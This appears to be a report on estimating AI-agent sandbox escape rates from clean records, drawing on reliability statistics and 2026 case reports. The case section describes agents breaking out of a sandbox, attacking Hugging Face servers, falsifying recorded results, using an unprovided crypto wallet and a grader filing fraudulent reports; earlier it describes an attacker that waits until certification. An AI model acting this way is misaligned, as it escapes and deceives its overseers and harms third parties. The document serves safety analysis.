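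Published totals often include runs in which no failure could have been recorded. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, reports that 14,430 of 84,600 attempts, or 17.1%, failed at least one safety criterion. But some of its tasks have no safety criteria, so attempts at them can't count as safety failures. The failure rate on tasks with safety criteria must therefore be higher than 17.1%.

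Lia and Dipta measured how much this matters in their own experiment by recording whether each planted text had reached the agent. Instructions hidden in records, a common form of attack, reached the agents in 56% of runs that contained all the applicable hazards. The agents obeyed them in 10.2% of all of these runs, but in 19.5% of the runs in which they had seen the instructions. Stronger agents also came across more of the planted texts, probably because they explored more of the records, so an agent's opportunities can grow with its skill.

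Crashed runs should also be counted separately. Singh distinguishes the episodes the experimenters planned from those that produced a result. If the planning software crashes, the episode uses up part of the testing budget but is not a success for the defence. Similarly, a sandbox run that stopped at the first step because of a configuration error should not count as a clean run.

### Escapes that nobody notices

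Anthropic's first search of its logs missed one of its four incidents, so developers should not assume that detection is perfect. They should measure the detection probability where they can instead of guessing it, for example by staging escapes and counting how many the reviewers catch. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers would catch at least 90% of escapes, a developer would have to stage 29, and the reviewers would have to catch them all.

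Lia and Dipta tested their grading software on 21 runs with known outcomes, and it classified all of them correctly. That is a good sign, but the rule of three applies to the detector as well as to the barrier, and no errors in 21 trials leaves an upper bound of about 13% on the detector's error rate.

Staged escapes will probably make detection look better than it is. The people who stage them know roughly what triggers the alarms, and the sample will leave out any kind of escape that nobody has thought of. A developer could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by having outsiders design the staged escapes.

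### What reaches the public

People outside a company see only what it chooses to publish or has to report. Lin and colleagues describe gaps in the public data on self-driving cars. California's older reports left out tests in simulation, on private roads and, in some cases, in other states. Federal crash reports can be incomplete, and several may describe the same crash. The company usually has the best data on how far its cars drove and what went wrong, but it has a stake in the results. Lin and colleagues still see value in company studies, since outsiders often can't do the analysis at all. They ask companies to be open about their methods and to let others repeat the work where possible.

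Failed attempts seem especially unlikely to become public. Of the 92 failures without an attacker in *The Agent Incident Registry*, 87 had already led to a bad outcome. Near misses are surely more common than five in 92, but people seldom have a reason to publicly report a blocked action. Outsiders therefore find it very hard to estimate how many failed attempts a company with a clean record has had.

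Even when developers publish a result of zero, they often leave out information needed to interpret it. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents included information on how strongly the trials depended on one another.

Singh searched eight developers' documents from January 2025 to August 2026 for zero and near-zero results. For each developer, Singh looked for the earliest suitable document that gave a count. Seven developers had a claim to examine, and only three of those claims included a count.

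| Developer and model | Published result | What the developer counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 succeeded | Attempts at one task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 solved | Reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 tries at each |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 solved | Hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 tries at each |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Within the safety threshold | Not stated |
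| xAI, Grok 4 | Below professional ability | Not stated |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No plausible catastrophic risk enabled | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-Mini | 0% defect rate for self-harm | Not stated |

Singh found no suitable document for the eighth developer, Mistral, among 50 news posts. Developers could report clean sandbox records in the same ways, although none of these results is about containment.

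If a developer doesn't report the number of trials, a reader can't calculate a bound on the failure rate. "0%" might mean no failures in twenty trials, none in a million, or a few in a thousand, rounded down.

Even when a developer reports a denominator, the upper bound on the success rate depends on what the developer counted. Anthropic's model solved 0 of 4 challenges, with 30 tries at each. If the four challenges are a random sample of a larger class, the 95% upper bound on the share of that class that the model could solve within 30 tries is 53%. For any one of the four challenges, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per try is 9.5%. If all 120 tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, that bound would be 2.5%. But the four challenges probably differ in difficulty, and tries at the same one tend to fail for the same reason.

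Statisticians roughly correct for such clustering by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of trials in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Kaur applies this correction to safety benchmarks. With 30 tries per challenge and a correlation of 0.1, the 120 tries give about as much information as 31 independent ones. OpenAI's ten attempts at one task could put an upper bound of 26% on the model's success rate at that task, but they give almost no information about other tasks.

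Repeated tries are still useful because they are more likely to reveal a rare failure. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether harmless requests lead agents into harmful actions, gives an agent five attempts at each task and counts the task as safe only if all five are clean. An agent with a 10% chance of misbehaving on each attempt, independent of the others, would pass only about 59% of tasks. A developer who counted attempts instead of tasks could report the same results as 90% clean.

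Singh's audit covers at most one claim per developer, so it can't show how common these practices are. A developer whose selected claim has no denominator may well give denominators elsewhere.

### What the overall rate is good for

An operator might reply that if the agents do useful work and don't escape, it matters little whether that's because the barrier is strong or because they have no interest in leaving. A million runs without a recorded escape do put an upper bound of 3 in a million on the rate of recorded escapes, and the bound holds for future runs with the same mix of agents and tasks. In another 100,000 such runs, the operator can expect at most 0.3 recorded escapes.

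This is a good reply. Safety researchers use overall rates in the same way for cars. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with benchmarks for human drivers, and they regard this kind of comparison as stronger evidence than crash counts alone. The comparison doesn't require a count of how many times a child ran into the road, but the human benchmarks must match the conditions in which the cars drove.

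However, the operator's claim covers only recorded escapes. If people notice only half of all escapes, the bound on actual escapes is 6 in a million. The claim also applies only to the average run. Suppose 1% of the million runs involved security work, where agents have more reason to probe their surroundings and are better at it. Those 10,000 runs without a recorded escape give a bound of 3 in 10,000 for security work, a hundred times the overall bound of 3 in a million.

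The claim is most dangerous when it is used to justify relaxing another safeguard. Suppose attempts are rare because the operator gives agents only simple tasks. After a million clean runs, the operator decides that the sandbox is secure and starts assigning harder work, and attempts rise from 1 run in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The record is still consistent with 3% of attempts succeeding, so the bound on the escape rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000, which would allow 300 escapes over the next million runs.

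An attacker who can influence the agent may also wait for the right moment. Singh proves that if an attacker behaves exactly like an absent one until the system has its certificate, and nobody checks the system afterwards, then changing the statistical test alone cannot prevent the later harm. The evaluator would see the same results with or without the attacker, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for any number of trials. In one of Singh's simulations with the two robots, the robots got their certificate after the third episode, and the attacker did nothing until the fifth. Of the 36 usable episodes that followed the certificate, 34 contained a dangerously close approach.

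## Past safe operation when the agent or its setting changes

Developers replace their models often, so a clean record usually comes from an older agent than the one about to run. The new agent may also face different tasks in a different sandbox. Engineers have dealt with records like this for decades. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised NASA for treating successful flights as evidence that the next one would be safe.

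NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, which would mean losing about one in 300 years of daily launches. Its working engineers put the chance nearer 1 in 100. In preflight reviews, officials often accepted a known weakness because earlier shuttles had flown with it and come back.

One such weakness was in the rubber seals of the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded them on some earlier flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The seals were likewise designed to have no erosion at all. He compared relying on past flights to Russian roulette,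 where surviving one shot is "little comfort for the next." Nobody understood why some flights caused more erosion than others, so nobody could rule out three times as much on the next flight.

Feynman accepted past flights as evidence but thought NASA had ignored the most informative part of them. If the chance of failure isn't tiny, a reasonable number of flights will produce near failures, and the eroded seals were one such warning. For a sandbox, the equivalent might be an escape attempt that got through one barrier and was stopped by the next. A developer who counts only escapes will report the same clean record whether or not such attempts occur.

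He found a similar problem in the shuttle's main engines. US aviation regulators count a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Some of the shuttle's blades had cracked, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. A developer could likewise keep a record of no escapes by narrowing what counts as an escape.

### Starting from beliefs one can defend

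Besides an old record, a developer usually has other evidence, which may include a review of the new sandbox's design or tests of the new model's skills. A Bayesian calculation can combine this evidence with the results of new runs, but it needs a complete prior, which is hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference instead asks the assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

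Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. One of their examples was Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main safety software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. Regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, after a review of the whole plant found that this would be enough. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

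Bishop and colleagues worked out when that is justified. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree 1 − *x* that the failure probability is at most *y*, and can defend no other belief about it. The worst prior puts the favourable part of that belief at exactly *y* and the remaining *x* on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

*y*(1 − *x*) + *x*.

The doubt *x* adds almost its full value to the answer. An assessor who believes the figure is 1 in 10,000 has to be 99.91% sure of that belief, much more than reasonably confident, to treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

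A few demands without a failure quickly lower the worst-case chance of failure, because they rule out a system that always fails and make one that often fails very unlikely. If an assessor is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000, the worst-case chance falls from about 1 in 95 before any testing to about 1 in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure. It never falls below 1 in 2,000, however long the record grows, because the worst prior contains no lower failure rate. To justify a lower figure, the assessor has to defend another belief, for example that there is some chance the system has no faults.

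A conservative estimate is cautious only for the claim it was calculated for. The prior that gives the lowest chance of getting through the next run safely may not give the lowest chance for the next million, so a developer can't calculate a cautious figure for one run and extrapolate from it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that the worst-case prior also depends on what the assessor observed and on the statistical model. If the model treats runs as independent and they aren't, the worst case it gives may be too optimistic.

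### When a small doubt dominates the risk

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply this reasoning to systems that are about to enter service. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong a thorough safety assessment can be. In their numerical example, a safety argument concludes that the chance of an accident is at most one in a billion each time the system operates. The assessors are 99% confident in the argument, and sure that even if it is wrong, the chance is no more than 1 in 1,000. The worst-case chance of an accident is then

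0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the figure in the safety argument. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. An argument for one in a trillion, held with the same confidence, would leave the risk practically unchanged, while halving the doubt would halve it.

The same calculation applies to a new model in an old sandbox. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the new model will escape at most once in a million runs, and certain that the rate is at most 1 in 100 if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, the chance of an escape is about 1 in 2,000 per run, or five expected escapes in 10,000 runs. That figure averages a 95% chance of almost certainly no escapes and a 5% chance of about a hundred, so the actual number is unlikely to be close to five.

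A developer can rule out an error that large with only about 300 clean representative runs. Smaller errors take more runs to rule out. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, assessors have 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. They need 1,000 clean demands to bring the worst-case risk down to 1 in 10,000, still ten times that limit.

### Runs that succeed or fail together

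These calculations treat runs as independent. Kaur's correction for clustered trials helps when a developer can estimate how strongly the trials depend on one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers the case where assessors think their tests are probably independent but can't be sure.

The model has two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the chance that one failure is followed by another. If those are equal, the tests are independent. If every failure is followed by another, the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing them all, whether there were ten tests or ten million, so the assessor would learn nothing from extra tests.

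Salako and Zhao considered assessors who were initially 60% to 83% confident that a system failed at most once in 10,000 demands. If these assessors assumed the test outcomes were independent, their confidence approached certainty as tests without failures accumulated. If they allowed a 5% chance that the outcomes were positively correlated, their worst-case confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero.

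A simplified example shows how a longer clean record can lower confidence in a system. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that runs are independent and that an agent escapes in 1 in 100,000 of them. The developer assigns the remaining 5% to a worse system, where the agent escapes either in every run or in none, with a 1 in 100 chance that it escapes in every run. The chance of seeing 100,000 clean runs is 37% with the better system and 99% with the worse one, so such a record lowers the developer's confidence in the better system to 88%. After 300,000 clean runs, that confidence is just under 50%. After a million, it is below 0.1%, because even the better system should have had about ten escapes by then.

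The result depends on two assumptions that a developer might reject. It assumes the worst prior consistent with the stated beliefs, which puts all the doubt about positive correlation on bad systems. It also assumes that the failure rate cannot be exactly zero. A perfect barrier would explain a clean record of any length, and Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which allowing for one brings the cautious answer much closer to the ordinary one.

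The sensible response to a very long clean record is to keep it and find out why it is so clean. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may have been too easy or that the checking may have missed failures. Both are serious possibilities for AI agents, whose runs may share the same model, similar tasks and a single monitor. If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of escape, it will miss that kind in every run. A developer would need evidence against shared causes like these before treating a million runs as a million independent tests.

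In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find cases where a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. An isolated failure can help because it shows that the tests can produce a failure and that someone can detect it. It also rules out the extreme case in which every failure leads to another. But each further failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. A developer can get some of the same reassurance more safely by staging escapes and by running agents in sandboxes with known weaknesses.

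### Carrying a record to a new setting

IEC 61508, an international safety standard, counts past operation as evidence only if the record concerns an identical system in identical conditions of use (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*). Under that rule, a clean record with last year's model is no longer evidence once the developer installs a new one. Salako and colleagues think this is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record should still count as some evidence. They propose that assessors state how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and give their evidence for it.

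Some of the evidence they describe would carry over well to containment. If a developer puts a second, independent barrier around the same agent and leaves the first unchanged, the agent has to pass both to escape, so the escape rate should not go up. Repairing a known flaw should also help, though repairs sometimes introduce new flaws. In each case, the assessor has to allow for the small chance that the change made escape more likely.

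A developer can also test in harsher conditions than the agent will meet in use. A system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each type of task, weighted by how often each type comes up. Suppose agents escape in 1 in 1,000 runs of security work and 1 in a million runs of anything else. If half of the test runs are security work, the escape rate in testing is about 1 in 2,000. If only 1% of deployed runs are security work, the rate in deployment is about 1 in 91,000, so a clean record from those tests is a cautious guide to deployment. But if the developer tests with 1% security work and deploys with 50%, the escape rate in deployment will be about 45 times the rate in testing.

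None of this covers the most common change, which is a move to a more capable model. The new model may be better at getting through a barrier, but it may also be less inclined to try, so the escape rate could rise or fall. Claiming that the rate won't rise would require evidence about both ability and willingness. Better performance at the model's job doesn't support that claim and may count against it.

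Even with a good case for "no worse", old evidence may be worth much less than new. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give a numerical example of a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The assessor wants to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 driving scenarios. They start with these beliefs:

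- For each season, they are 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- They are 90% confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate, partly because only 9% of summer scenarios are hazardous, compared with 14% in winter.

With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the worst-case confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each is worth roughly an eighth of a summer scenario. Further winter driving raises confidence less and less, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how high it can go. If a developer has a million old runs, most of them could therefore make no difference.

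The exchange rate of 1,000 for 120 is specific to this example, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for AI agents. The calculation also assumes that the car and its software stay the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. An equivalent case for containment would keep the model, tools and sandbox the same, change only the tasks, and include some evidence that the new tasks were no riskier. A developer might meet those conditions by moving a proven agent from security research to office work, but not by replacing its model with a newer one.

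### From a few tries to a long campaign

The setting also changes when evaluators give an agent a few tries and users give it hundreds. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study this in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* for dangerous tasks that take several steps. Evaluators often divide such a task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and let it try several times. In a published evaluation from 2024, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts a deployed agent could make before these failures no longer showed, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task was at most 1%.

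The number of attempts for which the record supports the 1% limit depends on what happens after a failure. An attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports the limit for 169 attempts, which a computer-assisted calculation extends to 185. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the record supports the limit for only 10 attempts.

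Forty failures, ten at each milestone, don't rule out a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, an agent that starts over after each failure has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of getting the four successes in a row it needs from any given starting point. A series of 169 attempts has 166 possible starting points for such a run, which brings the total risk to just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, even if failures fall between them. Its chance is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

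An escape may also take several steps, although the evaluation wasn't about sandboxes. A developer using a record of failed attempts therefore needs to know what carries over from one attempt to the next. A failed attempt leaves the agent closer to starting over if every run begins in a fresh sandbox and the agent remembers nothing. If the agent keeps its files or notes, the same record may be evidence of safety for far fewer future attempts.

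Both figures also require that the agent's chance of passing each milestone in deployment is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the evaluation doesn't test it. It would be false if the agent learned from its failures, and it shouldn't be expected to hold for a better model. It can also be false when attempts share a cause. Suppose 10% of campaigns succeed at every step and the rest fail at every step. Tested separately, two milestones would each have a 10% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives a 1% chance of passing both at the first try, but the true chance is 10%. The calculation also leaves out any route to the goal that skips a milestone.

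### Widening use in steps

A developer who can't show in advance that an agent is safe for a million runs could start with a thousand and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast such an expansion can go, using self-driving cars as its example. The assessor starts with some probability that the system has no dangerous faults and assumes the remaining probability is distributed in the worst possible way. If the probability of no faults is 90%, a period of any length without mishaps gives about 94% confidence that a further period five times as long will also have none. With the same prior, 10,000 sandbox runs without an escape would give the same confidence in the next 50,000.

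The table gives the prior probability of no faults that an assessor needs for different expansions.

| Further operation, compared with the clean record so far | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| Half | 52% | 72% | 93% |
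| A fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| A twenty-fifth | 0.9% | 7.1% | 53% |

In the first row, almost all of the assessor's confidence has to come from before the first run. In lower rows, more of it comes from the clean record. If a developer thinks there is only a 7% chance that a sandbox has no way out, 10,000 clean runs give 95% confidence that just the next 400 will also be clean. Given how often researchers have found critical flaws in sandboxing products, a figure like 7% may be more realistic than 90%. High confidence before a launch has also been badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention that early space shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

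When use is growing, a clean record supports a shorter period of future operation. If a record supports five times as much future driving as it contains, one clean year supports the next five years for a fleet of constant size. If new cars join the fleet at a steady rate, that year supports only about another year and a half, because the larger fleet does the same amount of driving sooner. Use of an AI agent can grow much faster than a fleet of cars. If it doubles every month, the agent will complete five times its entire past operation in about two and a half months.

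The method stops working at the first mishap, which disproves the belief that the system has no faults. It also requires a constant failure probability, so neither the system nor its use can change, and past demands must be representative of future ones. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may hold for vehicles with limited tasks in closed places, such as a truck in a mine. For consumer cars with frequent software upgrades, they expect the basic method to apply only for short periods between upgrades, unless the maker can show that each upgrade is no less safe than the version before it.

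AI agents are much more like the consumer cars. To widen an agent's use in stages, a developer would have to keep the model, tools and sandbox fixed during each stage and be able to detect any escape. They would also have to draw each stage's tasks from the same mix as the next, instead of moving from simple tasks to harder ones. If they changed the model, they would have to restart the count of operation without escapes, unless they had good evidence that the new model was no worse than the old one.

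Even a fixed system may change its behavior over time, as with the attacker who waits for the certificate. Singh also shows that the worst-case expected harm grows in proportion to how long the system runs unchecked after certification, and that issuing the certificate later does not reduce this harm. A stepwise expansion therefore protects people only if they keep checking at every step, including the last.

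## Case reports: the escapes disclosed in 2026

The best-documented AI escape so far took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Unlike a count of runs without an escape, a detailed case like this shows how the containment failed and how long people took to notice.

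### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it left off several protections that are on the versions its customers use. These included filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. For much of its other work, OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

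OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, played a smaller part. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software through an internal service that fetched it from outside. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to get online, which makes this a breakout. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

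OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives a somewhat different motive. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have just handed in the flags.

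Someone who knew the test's real rules would not have predicted this motive. A developer estimating how often agents will try to escape has to consider both what the task rewards and what the agents may wrongly believe about it.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used a message board the agents had improvised, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, although agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few agents refused to take part.

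One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and hundreds of others could then build on its discovery. Runs connected in this way can go a long time without an escape and then produce hundreds within a few days, which is a serious problem for any calculation that treats runs as independent.

### Warnings before the breach

Agents had escaped the same environment before. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. On 26 May, other agents succeeded. An internal team saw some of this at about the same time, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't know how significant it was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

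On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought down the package service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Three early attempts to get online through the rebuilt service had failed on 6 July, but one succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild.

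Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face's own AI was integral to detecting it. The company cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July it connected the two incidents. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to the news site The Decoder.

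OpenAI needed 12 days to trace the July breakout to Hugging Face. By then, 55 days had passed since agents first got online through the package service. For much of that time, a senior manager could have said in good faith that no agent had escaped. More alarms alone would not have fixed this, because people saw agents online in May and looked into an alarm in June but didn't treat either as a reason to stop.

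OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different kind of escape. The same caution applies to an earlier experiment, in which OpenAI replayed a small set of already known cases of misbehavior by another internal model. New safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

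METR found at least 96 transcripts in which the agents had also falsified the recorded results of some of their actions. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which seems to conflict with the altered results in the transcripts METR received. The changes METR found were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, but METR couldn't rule out larger changes that it had missed. For a developer with no recorded escapes, a transcript that shows no sign of one is therefore weaker evidence if the agent had the skill to alter it.

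### Later disclosures

More cases came to light over the next three months. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had accidentally left hacking exercises connected to the internet after telling the models they were offline. One target's invented name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. This was an open-path crossing, like those Anthropic had disclosed a few days earlier. OpenAI's announcement also covered AISI's test runs, in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

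On 20 September, an agent in a training run used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alarm went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm. Detection had improved greatly since the summer, but the response was still slow enough that an agent doing something worse than asking questions could have done a lot of damage.

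An incident in Australia took much longer to discover. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a public inbox. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

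The Medicare case was serious, but it was probably not an escape. The agent got past a barrier belonging to the Australian government, not OpenAI's sandbox. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which suggests that some earlier agents had access by design.

The same question arises for many of the incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page. OpenAI published the first six reports under its new disclosure rules in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes them all as examples of misalignment, in which a model ignores instructions or does something its developers would not have wanted. This category is much broader than escape. In one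 case, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In another, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Counting all the cases on this page as "19 escapes" is therefore an overcount.

The table sorts the cases with enough published detail. Dates are for 2026.

| Case | Kind | Apparent reason | Who detected it | Delay until discovery |
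|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training agents get online, 26 May | Breakout | Files missing from their tasks | An OpenAI team, in part | Very short, but nobody stopped the activity |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Probably not an escape | Health research | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | About two months |
| Cryptocurrency payment, 26 June | Probably not an escape | To complete a task | OpenAI | More than two months |
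| Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Breakout | To pass a hacking test | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Two days or less for Hugging Face, 12 days for OpenAI |
| Irregular's exercise, disclosed 4 August | Open-path crossing | Mistook a real website for the target | Irregular | Not stated |
| Questions to a chatbot, 20 September | Breakout through a gap in a filter | To get outside answers | OpenAI's monitoring | 12 minutes |

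The September case is borderline. I count it as a breakout because the agent had to find the gap in a filter, but it is much weaker evidence of skill than the Hugging Face attack.

### Faulty tests or models that go too far

Commentators disagree about what went wrong. Some blame the infrastructure, citing systems not designed for autonomous agents and holes in the test environments. Tech Policy Press, for example, argues that the internet's ways of establishing trust suit devices and human users, not agents that make their own decisions. Others blame the models' behavior. Transformer, a publication about AI, called the Hugging Face attack "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control", because OpenAI didn't want it and the models did it anyway in pursuit of their goal. TechRadar objects to calling such models rogue, arguing that they were doing what their developers designed them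 to do.

Irregular's case was almost entirely an infrastructure failure. The model attacked what it took to be its assigned target, and a correct network setting would have prevented the harm. The Medicare case fits the second reading better, because nobody had asked that agent to break into anything and its behavior can be explained without a fault in the sandbox.

The case of the internal model whose misbehavior OpenAI replayed also fits the second reading. According to the newsletter Subtle Reality Shift, OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. The conflicting instructions were a fault in the set-up, but a model that gave enough weight to its operator's limits would have stayed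 in the sandbox.

The Hugging Face incident fits both readings. The test was faulty because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. If the tasks had been solvable, far fewer agents would probably have looked for a way out. But the agents also got past a rebuilt service within two days, which takes more than a careless setting and an agent that finds it by chance.

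Training seems to have encouraged this persistence. OpenAI found that agents in training had earned rewards after probing their surroundings in ways nobody intended, often when their usual tools were missing or broken. In one of the training runs behind the research model, such probing became more common over time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, made a similar argument in September. If the scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, he argued, it still gives the reward and makes cheating more likely next time.

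OpenAI also ran an experiment that helps separate the two causes. It gave agents ExploitGym tasks with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get, and found that this could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A clean record from agents set up this way would therefore have been much weaker evidence about the sandbox.

The two causes need different repairs. Correcting a network setting closes that route for every agent. If the agents keep looking for a way out, closing one route does not reduce the number of attempts, and the next breakout depends on how many flaws remain. At least one flaw remained after the July rebuild.

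### Why the cases give no escape rate

A single breakout is enough to show that current agents can escape a sandbox that a leading developer had tested, and that they may do so without being asked. The cases also reveal specific failures to look for elsewhere, such as a flaw in a supporting service or an automatic stop that doesn't work.

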